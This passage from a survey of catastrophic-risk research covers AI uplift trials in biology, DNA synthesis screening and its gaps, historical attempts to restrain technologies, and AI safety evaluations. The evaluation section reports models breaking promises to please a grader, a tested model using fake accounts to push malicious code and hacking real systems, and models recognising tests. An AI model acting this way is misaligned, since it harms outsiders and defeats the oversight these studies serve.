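Other measurements suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in keeping human cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people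 had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance.

AI had a much larger effect on work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest.

| Outcome | Result with AI divided by result with internet only | 95% interval |
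|---|---|---|
| Completing the three central laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Completing a typical laboratory task, from pooled data (Hong and colleagues) | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |
| Accuracy on computer-based problems (Zhang) | 4.16 | 2.63–6.87 |

Experts without AI attempted four of the problem sets, and novices with AI outscored them on three. The two studies are compatible because laboratory work requires steady hands and the ability to judge whether cells look healthy, which people find hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Forecasters raised their estimates of epidemic risk on the condition that a model matches virologists on written problems, but such a model may help a beginner much less than its score suggests.

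Novices also used the models less effectively than they could have. In Zhang's study, models working alone often scored higher than the novices who were using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. People may get better at using models with practice, which could increase uplift even if the models stayed the same.

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, two weeks after GPT-5 became available to its participants, and AI companies have since replaced every model it tested. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case for the most advanced systems, and a trial with the models of late 2026 could find a much larger effect. But the trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials or combine the separate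 tasks into a single project.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

An attacker might need synthetic DNA, which laboratories routinely buy from specialist companies. Many of these companies compare each order with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If software finds a match, staff check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private organisations began working on safeguards after scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and that they developed the first screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s.

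Software that looks for similarity to known threats may miss a protein with an unfamiliar sequence but the same function, and AI tools can now propose such proteins. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), a study in *Science* by a team that included Microsoft researchers, tested whether existing software would detect AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins. The software missed thousands of them. The team then worked with the software's developers to update it, and the new versions caught about 97% of the variants judged most dangerous, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec.

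The remaining 3% does not measure an attack's chance of success, because the designs were computer predictions and nobody knows how many of the proteins would work. An attacker would also have to do the laboratory work that nearly everyone in the trial failed to complete. The 97% result, in turn, applies to only one set of designs. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a later test of four updated tools on shorter pieces of disguised sequences, which are harder to recognise. Two tools performed well without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz, who works at Microsoft, still considers it urgent to develop methods that rely less on comparing sequences.

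Screening also catches only dangerous orders that go through it. If 80% of suppliers used a tool that caught 97% of dangerous orders, and attackers picked suppliers at random, the system would catch about 78% of them. Attackers who knew which suppliers were lax would choose those instead. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that also helped pay for the laboratory trial. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and wants bad actors who rely on public information to be unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

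In the United States, screening rules apply through research funding. A 2024 framework required scientists with federal life sciences grants to buy from suppliers that said they screened orders. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced it with a stricter policy. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the new policy has the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) verify the screening, instead of relying mainly on suppliers' assurances.

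Suppliers on the approved list must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. These machines must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The requirements take full effect in October 2027.

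Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that do not screen orders. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and that a later administration could revise the policy. It wants Congress to pass a law covering every supplier, and bills are before both chambers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep access to the American market.

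### Tests for harmful goals in AI systems

Uplift trials measure what people can do with AI. Researchers also study what an AI system might do against people's wishes by putting it in a situation where what its developers want conflicts with some other aim.

One possible source of conflict is reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's attempts and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The model might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, which is called reward-seeking. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

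*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish models that follow their developers from models that seek reward. The team, from OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewards finishing a task, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. In the second, the grader rewards honesty, while the leaders prefer finishing the task. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. A model that follows its developers should break the promise more often after training on the second set, and a reward-seeker more often after training on the first.

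The team used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run, which included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was far more responsive to what it had learned about the grader. To check whether it had simply become more responsive to any document, the team repeated the experiment with harmless preferences, such as which quotation mark to use in code, and set different authorities against one another. Over the training run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other.

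These percentages do not show how often o3 would break a promise in ordinary use, because the saved versions lacked the safety training that companies normally add and the documents gave them false beliefs. The difference between the two copies is more informative than either rate. It supports part of Carlsmith's six-premise argument, that training can produce aims the developers did not intend, although breaking a promise in a coding exercise is very different from seeking power over people.

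A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, accidentally produced more alarming behaviour. The institute was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

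The observed rate was 21% (nine of 43 runs), but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The test shows that the model would pursue an assigned goal at other people's expense, which does not require any wish to harm them. It included no comparison designed to reveal the model's motives.

### The dispute over artificial settings

Sceptics object that a model in a contrived scenario may be acting out a story, so its misbehaviour reveals little about what it would do in real use. Others worry that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Højmark and colleagues saw examples of this in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which treated a conflict between users and the grader as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. The team had changed the o3 versions' beliefs through training, instead of stating the grader's preferences in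 the instructions, partly to make such recognition less likely.

AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being evaluated.

Passing a safety test is much weaker evidence that a model is safe if harmful models can recognise the test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful goal, and that a model without one passes 95% of the time. If a harmful model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is harmful to about 2%. If a harmful model usually recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to 9.5%. A reward-seeking model would be especially likely to pass, since a safety test is another kind of grader.

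A model can do real damage while treating a situation as pretend, which weakens the sceptics' objection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet, and they broke into other organisations' systems. The false instructions make these cases weaker evidence of harmful goals.

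Such cases seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The search may have missed some, because an automatic filter first narrowed the transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four cases.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI companies combine results like these into overall judgements of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, where AI systems act on aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped its tests, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from less severe kinds. It concludes that the risk of catastrophe was low. The limitations it lists include that models might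 recognise tests more often than it believes and that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for the testing organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training reassured them much less. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

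The review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing, and later assessors have had more access. If three outside specialists read the company's own account and were not persuaded by it on misalignment, the case for safety depends heavily on what the models cannot yet do.

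That kind of reassurance becomes weaker as models improve. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from models in use in the summer of 2025 to be "very low, but not fully negligible". A year later, the company called the risk "low". The reports differ in scope, so the change in wording is not a reliable measure of how the risk changed.

A second METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examines the danger that AI might speed up AI research. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but says those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

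### From one link to the whole chain

A positive result in one of these experiments shows that a link can hold. The AISI test, for example, showed that an AI system can act against outsiders while pursuing a goal somebody gave it, so establishing this no longer requires a theoretical argument. A negative result applies only to the systems, people and conditions tested. The laboratory trial cannot rule out a large uplift from later models, or from the same models used by someone with two years of training.

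Neither kind of result gives a probability of catastrophe, because the other steps toward one remain unmeasured. If AI made people 1.4 times as likely to complete the laboratory work for a biological attack and changed nothing else, the risk from such attacks would also rise by a factor of 1.4. A risk of 1 in 1,000 would become about 1 in 700, and a risk of 1 in a million would become about 1 in 700,000. The trial does not measure the original risk. The risk would also rise by a different factor if easier laboratory work tempted more people to try, or if most serious attackers already had the skills.

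The gap is wider for AI systems. Getting from nine bad runs in 43 to a permanent loss of human control would require systems that seek power on a large scale, escape detection and defeat people's efforts to stop them. Researchers can safely test only for early signs of these behaviors.

Ratios can still help a government choose between safeguards. If two measures cost the same, and one stops 90% of attempts at a given step while the other stops 50%, the first is better value regardless of the overall probability of catastrophe.

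## Past and present attempts to restrain dangerous technologies

Screening and testing make a technology safer while development continues. Governments and scientists have sometimes gone further and tried to hold a technology back by banning it, refusing to fund it or agreeing not to build it. Sceptics of proposals to pause AI often say such restrictions never work, because anyone who ignores them gains an advantage. In the four cases below, specialists warned of a danger early and asked for limits, with very different results.

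### The Baruch Plan

In 1944, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, the physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt that an arms race would follow unless countries controlled the technology together. That September, two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up with the United States within four years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how such warnings led to an official American proposal for international control and explains why it failed.

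In March 1946 a group of consultants that included J. Robert Oppenheimer drew up the Acheson–Lilienthal Plan. They thought inspections alone could not stop a government from cheating, so they wanted a United Nations authority to own all the raw material for bombs and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would gain a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages, but the plan set no date for it to stop making new ones.

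Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan at the UN, made it tougher by adding swift punishment for violators, removing the Security Council veto in atomic matters and making a survey of Soviet resources the first step. The Soviet Union replied with a plan that kept the veto and required countries to destroy all atomic weapons within three months, at a time when only the United States had any. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

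Baruch made the veto his main point of dispute, although it hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could threaten war whatever the Security Council decided. Inspection was a deeper difficulty, since inspectors thorough enough to find a secret bomb programme would also learn where to aim an attack on it. The order of the steps in Baruch's plan was also a problem. The Americans could find out what uranium the Soviets had and then withdraw with their own bombs intact. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and many American officials expected to stay ahead for years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

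Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They doubt that better diplomacy would have changed the result. They can imagine success only in very different circumstances, for instance if Stalin had died in 1945 and his successors had been more accommodating, or if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong. This is an informed judgement, because historians know less about Soviet thinking than about American thinking and cannot test how events in 1946 might have gone differently.

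The Baruch Plan was meant to prevent nuclear war, but one proposal for enforcing it could have started one. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot urged the United States to threaten to bomb the Soviet Union's atomic facilities unless it accepted the plan.

According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, the UN dissolved its atomic commission in 1952, and governments settled for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957 with far weaker powers than the plan had proposed. The number of nuclear bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

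### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

Biologists had more success in the 1970s, when the people who saw the danger were also the ones who would have to stop their own experiments. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped, and he put the experiment off. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that used DNA from animal viruses.

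About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the halt. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Minimal-risk work required little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating and smoking. High-risk work required air locks, showers and equipment to sterilise waste and exhaust air. For many experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, so that one safeguard would remain if the other failed. A few experiments, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants.

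Scientists kept to the halt, and no known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA. But they gave up little, because the halt lasted about seven months and the technique had hardly any commercial uses yet. NIH began to relax its rules in the late 1970s, as experiments suggested that the dangers were smaller than people had feared. Most of the research would probably have done no harm without Asilomar, though nobody could have been sure of that in 1975. The case is therefore poor evidence that restraint averted a disaster, though it is good evidence that scientists can stop work and agree on rules quickly.

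Critics object that scientists set the agenda and judged their own work. The organisers confined the meeting to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments in the city while a board of local residents studied them. The board let the work go ahead with extra safeguards, which shows that public involvement need not lead to a ban.

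Leaving out weapons was a more serious gap. The Soviet Union was secretly starting to use genetic engineering in a huge biological weapons programme, which rules for university laboratories could not affect.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In January 2012, after Fouchier's group and another in Wisconsin had made bird-flu viruses that spread between ferrets, influenza researchers also agreed to a voluntary halt on such experiments. They planned to stop for 60 days but stopped for about a year. Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, they never persuaded their critics that the remaining risk was acceptable. In October 2014, after accidents in federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. It asked researchers who already had grants for such work to stop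 voluntarily.

The pause lasted until December 2017, when the government replaced it with reviews of individual projects. The reviewers later approved bird-flu work by both groups that had started the dispute. By 2022 they had considered only three projects, because funding agencies referred only projects that they expected to produce a potential pandemic pathogen.

Nobody can tell whether the pause prevented a disaster. If it stopped work at ten laboratories for three years, it would have removed a 0.3–3% chance of a pandemic, based on the accident rates that Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated. A laboratory-made pandemic was therefore unlikely in those three years even without the pause. Other countries and private funders could also continue the research, so some of it may have moved.

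In May 2025, as a broader 2024 policy was about to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" and write stricter rules. Agencies halted 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute that followed.

The United States Government (2026) published the new rules in July as its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. They ban federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that aims at, or has a substantial risk of, any of seven outcomes. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it evade immunity or treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Scientists whose work might have such an outcome need a recommendation from a new independent review body, which should normally decide within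 90 days. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The policy has large gaps. It generally allows purely computational work, including using software to design new biological agents. Universities that receive federal money must report privately funded experiments of the kind the policy covers, but the government can only encourage organisations without federal funding to adopt similar checks. A ban on private work would need an act of Congress.

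Marc Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters that it was so unclear how the rules would work in practice that they could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, accused the government of trying to frighten scientists away from all research on infectious disease. The ban might, for example, cover a scientist who makes a drug-resistant strain of tuberculosis to test a new medicine, even though tuberculosis is unlikely to cause a sudden global catastrophe because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports fears that the country will be less prepared for outbreaks. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026.

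### Mirror life

The same policy bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms, which do not yet exist. Many of life's molecules can take two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA and RNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would be reversed. The bacterium could function as well as an ordinary one, but scientists would have to build it, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all those molecules at once.

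Some researchers wanted to make mirror cells, which might reveal something about the origin of life or serve as factories for drugs that the body breaks down slowly. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* describes a 2019 workshop whose participants recommended public funding for early experiments. That year the US National Science Foundation made two grants, worth nearly $4 million in total, to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

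A few people had seen the danger much earlier. In *Opening remarks* to a workshop at the US National Academies, Smith (2025) quoted a 1992 letter to *Science* warning that mirror life would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life. But nobody analysed the risk thoroughly until 2024. That December, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argued that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The 38 signatories included researchers who had long hoped to build mirror bacteria, and most of the group had at first doubted that the risk was major. Their warning deserves extra attention because some of them were giving up their own goal, although this does not prove their biology right.

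They worry first that the immune system might fail to clear mirror bacteria. Immune cells recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, and a reversed molecule may not fit, just as a right hand does not fit a left glove. The cells also cut an invader's proteins into pieces and display them, which helps the body make antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably lead to antibodies. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria that it failed to clear could multiply until they killed their host. They would not need to be adapted to one species, so they might infect a wide range of animals and plants as well as people.

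Outside the body, the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have trouble feeding because much of the food around them would have the wrong handedness. But many bacteria, including *E. coli*, can grow on simple nutrients that have no handedness. Adamala and colleagues add that genetic engineers could enable mirror bacteria to consume ordinary sugar.

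An invented example shows how these effects could balance out. Suppose ordinary bacteria double every day and their enemies kill half of them, so their numbers stay level. Mirror bacteria that doubled only every four days, but lost just 5% a day, would increase by about 63% in those four days. If they doubled only every 20 days, the same 5% daily loss would gradually wipe them out. Nobody can yet measure how fast mirror bacteria would multiply or die, because none exist.

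Much of the technical disagreement concerns this lack of evidence. Jewett (2025), in *Mirror Biology*, told the National Academies workshop that it was unclear how well a macrophage, an immune cell that swallows bacteria, could engulf and digest a mirror bacterium. According to the National Academies' summary, other speakers suggested that natural barriers might limit progress towards a mirror organism that could reproduce, or that it was too early to choose measures against the risk. Two of the signatories, writing for Think Global Health, estimated that somebody could build such an organism in 10 to 30 years, while *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives 10 to 50.

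These doubts are a good reason to do more research on mirror molecules, but a weak reason to build mirror bacteria. Chemists can make mirror drugs in other ways, so the bacteria would add little benefit, while the damage from an escape might be irreversible. Safeguards would not solve the problem. Scientists could make the bacteria depend on an artificial nutrient, but the bacteria might evolve to survive without it, and another laboratory could fairly easily remove the safeguard on purpose.

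Deciding which earlier steps to forbid is harder. Adamala and colleagues would ban making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and they suggest monitoring purchases of mirror DNA components. They want no new restrictions on other mirror molecules, and they want most research on synthetic cells to continue. But once scientists can build an ordinary bacterium entirely from synthetic parts, they could use the same method with mirror parts. Permitted research may therefore remove many of the current obstacles to making mirror life. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) notes that existing rules already fit synthetic cells badly, because some of these cells fall between chemistry and life.

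Nearly a hundred scientists, ethicists and policymakers discussed the warning about mirror life in Paris in June 2025. The Debrief reports a consensus there that scientists' self-regulation would not be enough, a clear departure from Asilomar. In November 2026 RAND published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra et al., 2026) as background for governments. Nicotra had signed the warning, so the guide is not a fully independent check on it. The same month, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported that researchers had proposed a way to detect mirror organisms.

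The American funding ban is the strongest step any government has taken so far. According to Huxiu, no country had passed a law against such research by September 2026, and scientists were still divided over whether to ban it. Holding back has been easy until now because nobody has been close to success and no company has had a product to lose. That could change if other research makes a mirror bacterium much easier to build.

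### Does restraint ever work?

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, one of the scholars who applied ideas from disaster studies to existential risk, surveys technologies that people delayed or abandoned. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. Maas has compiled a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need proper study.

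Restraint happens, but many of these examples do not show that people can resist a technology they badly want. The United States dropped its nuclear-powered aircraft partly because of cost, and long-range missiles could do the same job. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but batteries also stored far less energy than a tank of petrol. The abandoned nuclear programmes are stronger evidence because everyone knew the weapons worked, though some countries could rely on an ally's weapons for protection.

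AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* looks at cases where the incentive to proceed seems to have been large. Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight might bring benefits worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but opposition from scientists and campaigners has blocked even small experiments. Many countries have banned or restricted nuclear power. During the COVID-19 pandemic, vaccine makers did not deliberately infect volunteers to speed up their first trials, although this might have made vaccines available more than a month sooner.

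In these cases, caution was partly self-reinforcing. Regulators can expect blame if they approve something that goes wrong, but little credit if it goes well. When a country builds fewer reactors, its engineers learn less about building them cheaply, so the next one is harder to justify. But a norm of caution can weaken quickly. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke a taboo on research into cooling the planet, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold in two years.

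AI Impacts' main doubt is whether anyone in particular stood to gain from cooling the planet. A country that did so would pay for it but share the benefit with everyone else, so its government may never have been much tempted. Restraint is also not always wise. AI Impacts estimates that limits on nuclear power have sometimes led to thousands of deaths a year, and that faster vaccine trials could have saved many more lives.

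### How far the lessons carry over

Both surveys searched for cases of restraint, so they cannot be used to estimate how often it succeeds. Maas's 160 candidates would imply a restraint rate of 80% if they came from 200 tempting technologies, but only 1% if they came from 16,000. Maas argues that people tend to undercount successes because they remember the weapons governments built better than those governments turned down. He is probably right, but the number of missing cases is unknown.

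It is also hard to tell how long a decision to stop would have lasted. Clancy points out that inventors have explored only a small and haphazard part of what is possible, which suggests that an invention one group gives up might never be made. But Clancy adds that there may be few useful inventions of a given kind and many routes to each, in which case someone else would eventually find the abandoned one.

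The four main cases differ in several ways at once.

| Case | What people had to give up | Could others carry on unnoticed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapons, 1946 | A decisive military advantage | Yes, without intrusive inspections | No agreement |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Some months of research | Yes, in small laboratories | Scientists kept to the halt |
| Enhanced viruses, 2014–17 | Federal grants in a narrow field | Yes, in small laboratories | Covered only work funded by the US government |
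| Mirror life, since 2024 | Distant and uncertain benefits | Less easily, while it needs large investments | No mirror organism so far |

People held back most readily when they had little to lose, but in those cases they might have stopped without much persuasion anyway. Four well-known examples cannot show how much of the difference in restraint depended on what people stood to lose and how much on how easily they could check on others.

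The comparison with AI is weaker still. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers tend to treat the Baruch Plan as a cautionary tale, though some have revived the idea of an international authority. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies lead AI development and that AI is already valuable throughout the economy. A country also gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate, but there is no obvious point where better AI stops being an advantage. Other differences make agreement easier. In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe judged that the great powers knew more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1946, and that their interests conflicted less.

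Maas notes that governments found it easier to abandon projects that took many years, earned nothing before they were finished and belonged to a single institution, and little of this is true of AI. AI projects may also be harder for inspectors to identify. Inspectors can recognise a half-built nuclear power station, but AI Impacts observes that a data centre training an AI system may look much like one updating a search engine.

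A restriction that works well by ordinary standards can also be inadequate. Nuclear waste is roughly proportional to the number of power stations, so a rule that stops 95% of them from being built prevents most of the waste. But if a single mirror bacterium or AI system could cause a global catastrophe, a ban that 19 out of 20 laboratories obeyed might only delay it.

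## Arguments for steering the direction and pace of technology

Without banning a technology, governments, companies and donors can influence which inventions arrive first, how quickly they arrive, and with what safeguards. Most authors in existential risk studies prefer this kind of steering to a general halt. They see new technology as the main source of danger, but also as necessary for a good long-term future.

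### Why the field does not oppose technology

In his preface to *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an introduction to the field, Martin Rees writes that he thinks the worst threats to humanity now come from people, partly through the misuse of biotechnology and computing. But he also writes that the planet cannot sustain the energy and resource demands of more than eight billion people without new technology. He concludes that scientists have a duty to promote beneficial uses of their work.

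Bostrom argues more broadly that giving up technology would itself be an existential catastrophe, because his definition of the term includes permanent technological stagnation. Cremer and Kemp quote his conclusion that "without technology, our chances of avoiding existential risk would therefore be nil", and object that it follows from his definition and not from evidence about danger. Rees's argument does not depend on this definition, but it supports only the technologies that people need, such as clean energy and vaccines.

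The Future of Life Institute says its mission is to steer transformative technology towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks. In January 2017, it invited AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to Asilomar, where they drew up the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, keeping only those that at least 90% of participants supported. The first principle is that AI research should aim to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". Other principles are that developers should not compromise on safety to win a race, and that systems that can improve themselves should be strictly controlled. The last is that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, rather than one state or organisation.

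Hardly anyone would defend harmful technology, so agreeing to avoid it resolves little, and disagreements begin with more specific proposals. A company that wants to sell a new drug must first show a regulator evidence from trials. The Asilomar principles set no such requirement for AI and made nobody responsible for enforcing one.

### Differential technological development

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. He thought humanity would probably obtain most important technologies eventually if it kept inventing, but that people could still influence the order in which they arrived. He wanted defences against destructive nanotechnology to exist before many groups could build it. In biology, he favoured faster work on vaccines, drugs and sensors, and slower work on anything that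 would help make biological weapons.

*Differential technology development* (2022) developed the idea into a principle for governments, companies and donors. It distinguishes three kinds of protective technology. For a coal-fired power station, carbon capture equipment is a safety technology, because it makes the station itself less harmful. A sea wall is a defensive technology, and solar panels are a substitute. Climate policy is the main precedent, since governments have deliberately sped up low-emission energy. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024) presented the same approach under a new name.

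Engineered pandemics show how the principle might work for a danger that has not yet materialised.

| Technology | Use to defenders | Use to attackers | What the principle suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and ultraviolet lamps that clean indoor air | Remove or kill many airborne germs, including unknown ones | Almost none | Speed up |
| Factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine | Shorten an outbreak | Little | Speed up |
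| AI that designs proteins | New drugs and vaccines | Toxins that screening software may miss | Improve screening first, and limit access to the riskiest tools |
| Machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench | Faster research | A way to avoid suppliers' checks | Delay wide sale until the machines screen orders |
| Methods for making a virus spread more easily | Some warning of which strains to watch | Direct help with a weapon | Delay or stop |

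The risk from a dangerous technology depends on how long the threat exists before there is a reliable defence against it. Suppose small groups will be able to make a pandemic virus in ten years, and governments will be able to stop one reliably in fifteen. If the chance of an attack is 2% in each of the five years between, the total risk is about 10%. Bringing the defences forward by three years and delaying the dangerous methods by one would shrink the gap to one year and the risk to 2%. But a dual-use advance that brought both forward by three years would change neither the gap nor the risk.

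Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related approach in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for "decentralised" or "democratic". The essay appeared a month after the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which argued for advancing technology as fast as possible. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but wanted to steer development towards tools that help people protect themselves, such as clean indoor air, secure software and better ways to check information.

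Buterin worries more than Bostrom does about giving any authority the power to decide what others may build. He points to Switzerland, where mountains made invasion difficult and helped small communities govern themselves. He thinks technologies that favour defence can do the same worldwide, because people who can defend themselves rely less on a powerful authority to protect them.

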